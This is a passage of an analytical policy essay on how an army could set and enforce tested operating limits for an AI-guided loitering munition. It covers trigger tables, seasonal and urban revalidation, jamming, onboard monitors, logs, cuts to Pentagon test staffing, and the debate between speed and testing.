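The next is a sample check, in which the brigade flies the munition's camera over its own parked tanks and some local vehicles and buildings. As calculated earlier, testing it on 30 non-targets would almost certainly reveal a false alarm rate of 10 percent. If the munition fails, the brigade stops using it. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, so it justifies a return to normal use only after a minor change, such as replacing a broken camera with one of the same type.

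Under restricted use, a person must confirm each target. The munition described so far sends no pictures to an operator after launch, so the army would have to add a radio link. Without one, the brigade should not launch in restricted conditions. The operator also needs testing. The Department of Defense advises testers to check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias when a person acts as the backup for a trained model. Someone who has approved 40 correct targets in a row may not look closely at the next one. Snow also makes tanks harder to recognise for people as well as for the model.

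The remaining responses are a full operational test and a new senior review. Both take longer, so the brigade needs to know whether it may use the munition in the meantime.

The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems compares "task-based certification" to the way people in training qualify for one task at a time. Testers certify a system for limited operations, expand the certificate as evidence accumulates, and withhold it for tasks the system has not been shown to do reliably. The Department of Defense acknowledges that this takes considerable resources and that judging complex tasks can be subjective.

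### An illustrative trigger table

The table below shows how an army might write these rules for the munition. The numbers are invented, and another weapon would need different ones. In this example, the army tested the munition near Warsaw and later added a radio link.

| Change | Tested range | Trigger | Who must notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Cropland; buildings, trees and water cover up to 5% of the search area | Recent pictures show more than 5% | Mission planner | Up to 20%: human confirmation. Above 20%: no launch until a full operational test and new senior review |
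| Season | May to September; no snow; sun 25–61° above the horizon; visibility above 5 km | Any of these no longer holds | Weather officer | Human confirmation and a sample check; full operational test before normal use resumes |
| Sensor | Camera type A and the approved model | Any replacement of the camera or model | Maintenance crew | Same type of camera: sample check. Different camera or retrained model: no launch until a full operational test |
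| Population | Five other objects per armoured vehicle | More than 11 per armoured vehicle, or a new type of civilian vehicle | Intelligence officer | Human confirmation; also a sample check for a new type of vehicle |
| Adversary | Six vehicle types without camouflage; no decoys | First picture of a new disguise or decoy, or loss of an intact munition | Reconnaissance analyst | Human confirmation and a sample check; full operational test before normal use resumes |

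If several triggers occur together, the strictest response applies. If an important change is not in the table, the brigade requires human confirmation until testers have assessed it.

The fourth column assigns each number to a person who can check it, because a limit can fail when the people who can observe a condition don't know what value is dangerous. The Patriot crew at Dhahran knew how long their system had been running, but when the project office warned users, it didn't tell them how long was too long.

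The army can calculate the limit for population from the original test. With *n* other objects for every armoured vehicle, the earlier formula for the share of flags that are right becomes *r*/(*r* + *fn*), where *r* is the recall and *f* the false alarm rate. To keep that share at 80 percent or more, *n* can be at most *r*/(4*f*). With the measured recall of 92 percent and false alarm rate of 2 percent, the limit is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. A more cautious army would use the upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate, 2.9 percent, which reduces the limit to 7.

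Exceeding this limit may not require new test flights. If families return with the same kinds of tractor and car as in the test, the error rates should still hold, and the intelligence officer only has to count again. But counting is difficult when the enemy hides its tanks. If there are fewer tanks than the officer believes, the munition will make more wrong attacks than the army calculated.

### From summer to winter

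In the first move, the brigade stays in the same fields and only the time of year changes. On 1 October, the date triggers the table's season row. There is no snow yet, but the farmers have harvested the wheat, so the munition now flies over bare brown soil. Nobody listed bare soil as a condition, but the dates cover it, so the army was right to keep them in the table along with the limits on snow and sun.

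The brigade starts confirming each target and runs a sample check. The munition raises no false alarms on 30 non-targets, so the brigade keeps using it under restriction. The army can't complete the full test until snow falls. Winter is the most predictable trigger in the table, so the army could have avoided this delay. If testers had flown the munition over snow the previous January, the results would already be in the envelope.

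Snow arrives in December, and the testers spend three weeks flying. The munition finds 88 percent of the tanks but wrongly flags 3 percent of the other objects as tanks. Before the war, the army set a 2 percent limit on false alarms in snow, so the munition fails and stays under restriction.

The developer could now retrain the model on the new pictures. The retrained model would trigger the sensor row and need its own full test, including a repeat of the summer flights. The National Academies describe evaluating a retrained model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones. If retraining and testing took two months, the snow might melt before they were finished.

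Alternatively, officials could accept a false alarm rate of 3 percent and allow fewer civilian vehicles. By the same formula, the limit would fall from 11 other objects per armoured vehicle to 7, and at least 80 percent of flags would still be right. This is a reasonable compromise in empty winter fields. The rows therefore depend on each other, since a change of season can alter the safe amount of traffic. But the officials would be relaxing a pass mark after seeing the result, so the change should require a new senior review, where someone outside the brigade can refuse it.

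### From farmland to a Gulf city

The following July, the army sends the brigade to a city on the Persian Gulf. The munition, its camera and its model have not changed since the army approved them. The date is between May and September, there is no snow, and visibility is above five kilometres. A commander who checked only the weather and the calendar might conclude that the munition was inside its envelope.

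Checking the sun's angle would reveal part of the problem. Near Warsaw, the midday sun never rises more than about 61 degrees above the horizon. At 25 degrees north in early July, it reaches about 88 degrees, so a vehicle casts almost no shadow to its side. If the model learned to judge a vehicle's height from its shadow, it might confuse a tank with a flat trailer. The brigade could avoid the high sun by flying in the morning.

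It can't avoid the buildings. They cover far more than 20 percent of the search area, so the terrain row prohibits any launch until the army completes a full test and officials approve the new use. Buildings also block the view along streets, and the camera may have to look down more steeply than it did over farmland. In the radar experiments described earlier, steeper views caused some of the largest losses.

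Traffic is another reason to stop. If there were 200 other objects for every armoured vehicle, only about 19 percent of flags would be right even at the error rates from Poland, and an operator would have to reject about four out of five. Those error rates probably would not hold among buses, delivery vans and building machinery that are new to the model.

The test would need streets, local vehicles and different times of day, and the army might need months to arrange it. Before the move, once planners know that a deployment is likely, they can compare the city with the table and tell the commander to bring another weapon. The Department of Defense warns that commanders may use a system in a changed mission where it does not work, or leave it unused where it would. The table prevents the first error but could cause the second, since the munition might work well in the city's empty industrial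 outskirts. A limited test there could be quicker than testing the whole city.

After the move, a friendly army in the region might also drive some of the six listed vehicle types, which no row in the table covers because only the enemy drove them in Poland. The gap does no harm here, since the terrain row has already stopped the launch. A move to a very different place will usually set off several triggers, so one missing row matters less. A missing row is more dangerous when the condition it should cover is the only thing that changes, as with the captured carriers described earlier.

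### What if the most important conditions can't be listed?

This gap supports a broader objection to written envelopes, which is that the greatest dangers may come from civilian behavior, enemy intent, and combinations of conditions nobody imagined. A weather officer can measure visibility but can't tell whether the people in a pickup truck are fighters or farmers. If the table lists mainly what is easy to measure, a commander who has checked every row may feel safer than the evidence justifies.

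The National Academies' study supports much of this objection, calling it "a certainty" that deployed models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. The Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) adds that nobody can collect real data on situations that have not yet happened, and that even finding the gaps in a dataset can be very difficult. The Pentagon also recognises that a trained model's weak areas are hard to describe concisely to operators, because the model may fail in scattered conditions.

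Ordinary safety reviews can miss a lot. In one test of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, a team examined the aircraft with system-theoretic process analysis after the required reviews but before the flight. In this method, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, then ask what would happen if each command were missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

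This supports the objection, because the required reviews had missed 50 issues. But it also shows that people can find many unlisted dangers before a flight if they search methodically. For the munition, analysts could ask what would make the command to dive wrong even when the model has correctly recognised the vehicle. That question might lead them to captured carriers, surrendering crews and tanks the army has already destroyed. The quality of such an analysis depends on who takes part, so the group should include someone who knows the local population.

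An envelope can list the conditions that the army has tested and restrict use everywhere else, so the limits can be written down without foreseeing every danger. The army only had to record the sun angles in its tests, without knowing in advance that a high sun might cause trouble in the Gulf. Even if incomplete, such a list is much safer than an incomplete list of prohibited conditions, which would allow use in any condition that nobody had thought to prohibit.

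The default does not help if nobody checking the table can see the unlisted change. If every row still fits and nobody has heard about the captured carriers, the brigade will launch as usual. An onboard monitor may catch some unforeseen cases in flight. The Department of Defense suggests that it could check whether the input lies outside the data used to develop the model, or whether a very small change to the picture would change the result. If so, the munition could break off. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) also supports monitoring during operation. But the Department acknowledges that it is hard to define a many-dimensional safety boundary and check it in real time. A captured carrier also looks exactly like the vehicles the model learned to find, so a monitor may not flag it.

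Civilian behaviour and enemy intent also leave observable signs. An officer can't list every reason why farmers might drive at night, but can find out when the harvest starts, whether there is a curfew and when families return. The army can record the first time troops find ammunition in an ordinary lorry, even though it can't observe the enemy's plan to hide it there. These signs are imperfect and may appear late. If lawful targeting depends on what people are doing and no reliable sign exists, the army should not use the munition without human confirmation, even inside the tested ranges.

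The army can reduce the remaining risk by giving each permission an expiry date. Without one, the brigade could rely for years on a permission that no longer matched the war it was fighting. With a 60-day limit, for example, normal use would end unless an officer had reviewed recent attacks, spoken to local units and allies, and signed again. Regular tests by people trying to make the fielded weapon fail could inform that review, though according to the guidebook, they take staff and money and may disrupt operations. A 60-day limit might still come too late to protect the first crew of a captured carrier.

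## Can the limits be enforced in war?

A limit on the munition works only if software or a person stops the attack when the limit is crossed. Software can enforce some limits alone, but the rest depend on planners, commanders and testers, who may be exhausted, out of contact or under orders to hurry. The enemy will also try to defeat both the software and the human checks.

### Limits of area and time

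Before launch, the brigade can program the munition to stay within a rectangle on the map and fly for no more than thirty minutes. The time limit is more dependable because the munition's clock needs no outside signal. To stay inside the rectangle, the munition must determine its position. Small aircraft usually do this using signals from navigation satellites, which are so weak that a transmitter on the ground can jam them.

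A jammed munition can still estimate its position by adding up its movements since the last good satellite fix. But a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of about ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. Suppose the search area is 5 kilometres across and jamming starts when the munition is over the centre. After about 12 minutes, the munition could have left the area while its own data still placed it inside. To be sure of staying within the limit, it would have to stop searching by then.

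False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming, because the munition may keep searching normally in the wrong place. It can guard against them by comparing the satellite position with its own estimate of where it is and breaking off if the two disagree too much. It can also compare the ground below with stored pictures. But pictures taken in summer may match poorly after a snowfall, so weather that makes target recognition doubtful could make the position doubtful too.

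### Checks on the camera and software

Before arming, the munition can calculate a hash of its targeting model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. It then compares the hash with a signed list of approved versions. The list can also specify the camera type and confidence threshold, so that a brigade can't accidentally load an unapproved winter model or lower the threshold.

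The same signed file could contain the permission's expiry date. After 60 days the munition would not arm until an officer renewed the permission. People can forget a date on paper, but they would have to bypass this check deliberately.

These checks confirm which camera and model the munition has, not whether they still work well. A camera of the approved type passes even if its lens is scratched or its mount is bent. If the brigade has no link to receive a new list, an approved model also passes after its developers have found a serious fault in it. The Patriot crew at Dhahran had the same problem in 1991, when the corrected software arrived a day late.

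A brigade with expired munitions and enemy tanks approaching will want a way round the check. If the army provides none, technicians may disable the check altogether. An override that requires a named officer's approval and leaves a record is probably safer.

### Refusal in unfamiliar conditions

An onboard monitor can make the munition break off its attack when a picture looks unlike the targeting model's training data. Its benefit depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose snow raises the false alarm rate to 10 percent and the monitor stops 70 percent of the resulting wrong dives. The remaining rate is 3 percent, still above the army's limit of 2 percent for snow. Testers would have to fly the monitor over snow to measure that 70 percent, so the monitor can't replace the winter test.

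The enemy can also exploit the munition's refusals to attack. If it breaks off whenever it detects an unfamiliar pattern, crews can protect a lorry by painting stripes on it, even if the model would otherwise have recognised it. They don't need to make the lorry look harmless. After a few escapes, the brigade will press the developer to make the monitor less sensitive.

Any safeguard that stops a weapon automatically also gives the enemy a way to stop it. Where civilians or friendly troops are nearby, the army should usually accept that risk, because a dive onto the wrong target can't be undone, whereas another weapon can still attack a tank that this one refused.

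### Lost communications

For many changes, the trigger table in the previous section requires a person to confirm each target over a radio link. An enemy can jam that link in mid-flight, so the developer must decide beforehand what the munition will do if it loses the link. If it continues the attack alone, jamming removes the human check in the conditions where the army considered it necessary. Breaking off is the only option consistent with the restriction, but it lets the enemy protect its tanks by jamming. An optical fibre trailing behind the munition can't be jammed, but it limits range and can snag or break.

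According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to intervene in or end an attack, that weapons have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and that the people in charge receive enough monitoring data. All of these normally need a working link to the weapon, so such a law would protect people more reliably if it also specified what the weapon must do when the link fails.

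### Logs

Logs can show that someone broke a limit or that the munition's errors have increased, but they can't stop a wrong attack. The munition is destroyed when it attacks, so it has to transmit its record first. A useful record would contain the last picture, the score, the time, the estimated position and the model version.

Jamming makes these records misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose the enemy jams half of the munition's flights, and 20 percent of attacks from the jammed flights hit the wrong object, compared with 10 percent from the others. If both kinds of flight produce the same number of attacks, the true error rate is 15 percent. But the army receives records only from the flights without jamming, so it calculates a rate of 10 percent. It should therefore count missing records by district and, where the count is high, look for other evidence, such as pictures from a reconnaissance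 drone.

### When the enemy learns the limits

Enemy crews may notice that the munition never attacks in villages, or never flies in fog, and move their tanks accordingly. Keeping the limits secret helps for a while, but a captured munition or a few weeks of observation could reveal them. The worst side effect is that if the brigade can't launch where there are many civilian vehicles, enemy crews have a reason to drive among them, which exposes those civilians to the army's other weapons.

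A rule against launching in fog and snow does give the enemy a reason to seek them out, but this drawback is easy to overestimate. The enemy would seek them out anyway if the munition performed badly in them. The rule gives up only the correct attacks the munition would have made there, and it prevents wrong ones. The brigade can also plan for the gap by keeping another weapon for the excluded places and weather, such as a drone that a person steers all the way to the target.

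### Planners and commanders

Mission planning is the best time to enforce a limit, because planners have more time, information and alternatives than an operator watching a screen. Before launch, they can compare the date, the weather, the search area and the munition's version with the table. But their checks depend on accurate, current data. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Similarly, a planner who counted vehicles in a two-week-old picture could approve the munition for a district to which families had since returned.

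DoD Directive 3000.09 makes commanders responsible for using weapons in the ways they were tested and approved for. The same commanders are responsible for winning the battle, and they usually see the harm from going without a weapon sooner than the harm from a wrong attack. An officer who can suspend the munition therefore needs some protection from the commander whose attack would suffer. One solution is to let a local officer suspend it at once but allow only someone outside the brigade to lift the suspension.

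Officials can also misunderstand which limits exist. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive's 2023 text allows weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A commander who believed the official might assume that somebody would catch the munition's mistakes in snow, even though nobody sees its images after launch.

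The Cipher Brief describes a case in which a weapon's users were new to it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly approved lending a 20-kilowatt laser to Customs and Border Protection for use at Fort Bliss, on the Mexican border. In February, the agency's officers fired it at metallic party balloons that they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. They had not coordinated with the FAA, which soon afterwards temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The account doesn't indicate that a targeting model made the mistake, but it does suggest that lending a weapon to new users in a new place warrants a check even if the weapon works perfectly.

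### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to cut its civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require. He estimated this would save $300 million a year and argued that redundant work was slowing weapons deliveries to troops, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

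GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation, gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |

The office lost fewer people than the first row suggests, because only 106 of its 126 posts were filled in May 2025. It had also regained some posts by January, but few were on the land warfare team, which would probably oversee a munition that seeks out tanks.

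The number of programmes the office oversees stayed between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. Employees told GAO that some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight. The figures therefore don't show how many weapons lost oversight they still needed.

Staff also told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps. An office without electronic warfare specialists may not think to test for jamming and false signals, which defeat several of the technical limits described above.

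Weapons on a fast track receive the least attention. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the main accelerated route, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. In a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote that GAO had raised the concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests. They also wrote that the reorganisation had cut the office's budget by almost 80 percent, and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

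These staffing levels affect whether the munition would be retested at all. The directive has the DOT&E help monitor changed environments and decide which tests a changed weapon needs. If five people cover land warfare, a brigade that reports snow in December may wait weeks for someone to approve a test plan.

### Incident reports

If a fault causes one wrong attack in 50, a brigade that makes 20 attacks has about a 67 percent chance of seeing no wrong attacks and so missing the fault. If ten such brigades pool their results, the chance of seeing none in their 200 attacks drops to about 2 percent. This is the argument for a central repository like the one in the Senate bill.

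The repository depends on crews to report their mistakes, but a crew may not know what it hit, may fear punishment, or may be too busy to write a report. If crews reported only a quarter of their mistakes, those 200 attacks would produce one report on average, which an analyst could easily dismiss as bad luck. Automatic logs would help because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

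By the end of July 2026, the DOT&E had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes Congress's demands for an explanation. Troops and officials can still receive classified findings, but allied governments, outside researchers and many members of the public relied on the annual reports to learn which weapons had failed their tests and under what conditions.

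### What do the autumn 2026 orders require?

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 covers weapons against drones, mainly at bases and other sites in the United States. It would not apply to the munition, but it is the Pentagon's most recent statement on how to reconcile testing with speed. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), officials must treat delay as an operational risk, use relevant earlier test data to speed up comparable decisions, and use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

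A service that has reviewed a weapon's safety in a given configuration and use should not repeat the review unless "a material change creates a new risk". This wording improves on the directive's because a changed environment could count even if nobody has modified the weapon. Suppose a counter-drone system moves from an empty desert range to a base beside a busy airport. Its configuration is the same, but it now has to tell drones from light aircraft and party balloons. A careful official would call that a material change, but one in a hurry might decide that the use case is the same.

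Other provisions speed up the software approvals that let a system connect to military networks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the aim is to cut approval times from months to days or weeks for "tested, validated systems". Systems must therefore pass tests before they qualify for faster approval, but this wording does not specify which conditions the tests must cover.

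Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the guidance, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Recording this risk is reasonable, since a base without defences may lose people to a drone. But if officials must explain refusals but not approvals, they will find it easier to approve. An equal rule would also make them record the risk of acting on old test results.

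In November, five federal departments agreed to coordinate their work against drones. Their agreement includes a process for evaluating technologies before deployment, according to Singsit's *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats* (2026).

The plans for the new Autonomous Warfare Command contain less about testing. Its organisers, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". They also intend to measure success by how fast troops receive a solution that works at scale, not by paperwork milestones, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A test report could count as paperwork or as evidence that the solution works. The milestones Vincent reports from their 30 November memorandum cover career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander,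 but not testing.

### Can a retest keep up with the war in Ukraine?

The reports of striped lorries, mannequins and dummy launchers described earlier appeared between June and December 2026. None of them gives the date Russian forces first used each trick or the time Ukrainian developers took to respond, so the exact length of the cycle can't be calculated from these reports. But they suggest that an army should expect a new trick every few weeks or months.

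Whether a test fits inside that cycle depends on how long the test takes. Suppose new disguises appear at random, once every *T* days on average, and the army starts an *R*-day test as soon as each one appears. A finished test will then cover the latest disguise for a fraction e^(−*R*/*T*) of the time.

| Length of test | New disguise every 60 days | New disguise every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 97% | 94% |
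| 3 weeks | 70% | 50% |
| 3 months | 22% | 5% |

The army can easily finish a sample check before the enemy's camouflage changes. A three-week test is useful but often late, and a three-month test is nearly always out of date for camouflage. The three-month test may still be worth doing, because old disguises stay in use and the test also covers things that change more slowly. Winter comes once a year, so the army can spend months on a snow test and rely on the results for several winters if the model stays the same.

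The model may change, however. If a developer releases a new version every two weeks, each version will be replaced before it can complete a three-week test. The army could slow releases to one every two months, but the brigade would then use an older model for longer. It could also limit frequent updates to a small part of the software and run a fixed set of checks on each. An automated check against stored pictures can take hours, as Project Maven's developers found, but it can't include a disguise that nobody has yet photographed.

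Testing can also go faster if testers join a programme earlier. In December 2025 GAO recommended that Pentagon policy require programmes to involve testers early, test repeatedly, and use digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to Warren and Norcross.

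Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that new technology could make an AI policy outdated within six months. That is another reason to put the numbers in each weapon's approval, which officials can revise more quickly than the directive.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. In the counter-drone memorandum, he wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, a spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told Vincent that the policy treats "administrative delay as risk". The same reasoning applies to the munition. If it is the brigade's only defence against tanks, soldiers could die during three weeks without it, as could civilians in any town the tanks reach.

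A related argument is that armies will abandon strict rules in a crisis. The Army's ban on the Patriot's automatic mode lapsed once Scuds arrived, and the directive already allows waivers of the senior review. If a rule is certain to be waived, an army may do better with a weaker one that commanders will follow.

### The case for testing first

Senator Ruben Gallego argues that hasty use can also kill Americans and weaken US military power. In his letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned of the friendly fire and civilian harm mentioned earlier, and added that countries hosting American forces might respond to such incidents by restricting or withdrawing access to their territory, bases and airspace. That would give an adversary a reason to manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing an incident.

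On this argument, a changed environment concerns allies as well as testers. If the munition dived on a Polish farmer's tractor during the first snow, Poland might ground every similar weapon on its soil, even those that worked. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for such weapons, had staff working on civilian harm.

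Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The Patriot losses of 2003 show that a weapon used outside its design conditions can kill friendly aircrew. Gallego's letter cites no case in which an ally withdrew access after an autonomous weapon's mistake, or in which an enemy provoked such a mistake. Both events are plausible, since governments answer to their own voters and enemies already manipulate sensors, but nobody can yet estimate how likely they are.

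Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, is less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit their targets, but a weaker one in avoiding mistaken attacks where the victims are civilians whom nobody counts. They can't act on either interest if nobody has measured the weapon's errors in snow.

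Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the opposite view. In February, the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use, which the paper describes as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It calls for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The dispute with Anthropic concerned a supplier's terms, so it is only indirect evidence of how carefully the services test their weapons.

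### How much delay is worth it?

The two sides disagree more about long tests than short ones. Suppose a district has ten other objects for every armoured vehicle, and the munition performs as it did in summer, with 92 percent recall and a 2 percent false alarm rate. About 18 of every 100 dives would be at the wrong object. If snow raised the false alarm rate to 10 percent, the number would be about 52.

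The sample check on 30 non-targets takes a day or two and would almost certainly reveal a rate that high. Even a commander who cares only about destroying tanks should want to know this, because half of the munitions would otherwise be wasted. Only a very urgent threat would justify skipping the check.

A three-week test is harder to justify by this reasoning. It might show that the false alarm rate is 3 percent rather than 2, which would raise the expected number of wrong dives from 18 to about 25 in 100. Each of those seven extra mistakes could kill someone, but the brigade might also lose people during three weeks without the munition. The army can avoid much of this choice by allowing some use during the longer test.

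### Provisional release

Provisional release lets the brigade use the munition temporarily and under tighter limits while testers finish their work. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum similarly allows interim and time-limited approvals if some testing already supports them. The 30-object check could provide that initial evidence for the munition.

The tighter limits have to protect people even if the munition performs much worse than expected. Limiting the amount of other traffic in the target area is a good choice. Suppose snow has raised the false alarm rate to 10 percent and the sample check missed it. With ten other objects for every armoured vehicle, about 10 of the first 20 dives would be at the wrong object. In an evacuated strip with one other object for every armoured vehicle, about 2 would be. The brigade can enforce this limit by choosing where to launch, without relying on the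 model's performance in snow.

A cap on the number of attacks also limits the total harm, whatever the error rate is and even if every assumption is wrong. If the permission covers 20 munitions and three weeks, logistics officers can enforce the cap by delivering only 20.

Human confirmation is less dependable here, because it assumes that operators can recognise tanks in snow. The emergency procedure for the 737 MAX relied on a similar assumption about pilots, and it did not prevent the second crash. The army should therefore test the operators as part of the sample check, using the same snowy pictures with some tractors among them. The munition must also break off its attack if it loses the link to the operator.

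An evacuated strip near the front has few civilians, but friendly tanks may drive through it, and the model can't tell who owns a vehicle. Restricting the weapon to that strip could therefore reduce harm to civilians but increase friendly fire, unless the brigade keeps its own and its allies' vehicles out of the search area during each flight. If the revalidation was triggered by a report that an ally now drives captured carriers, provisional release is the wrong response until the allies have agreed on which areas to stay out of.

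Provisional release tends to become permanent, which is its greatest weakness. Once the brigade has the munition back, it has little reason to lend testers its tanks, aircraft and crews. If the test office has too few people, the test may never start, and the provisional permission becomes an ordinary one with no test to support it. The signed expiry date can prevent this only if extensions are hard to get. The army could refuse any extension unless test flights have begun, and leave the decision to an official outside the brigade who has seen the results so far.
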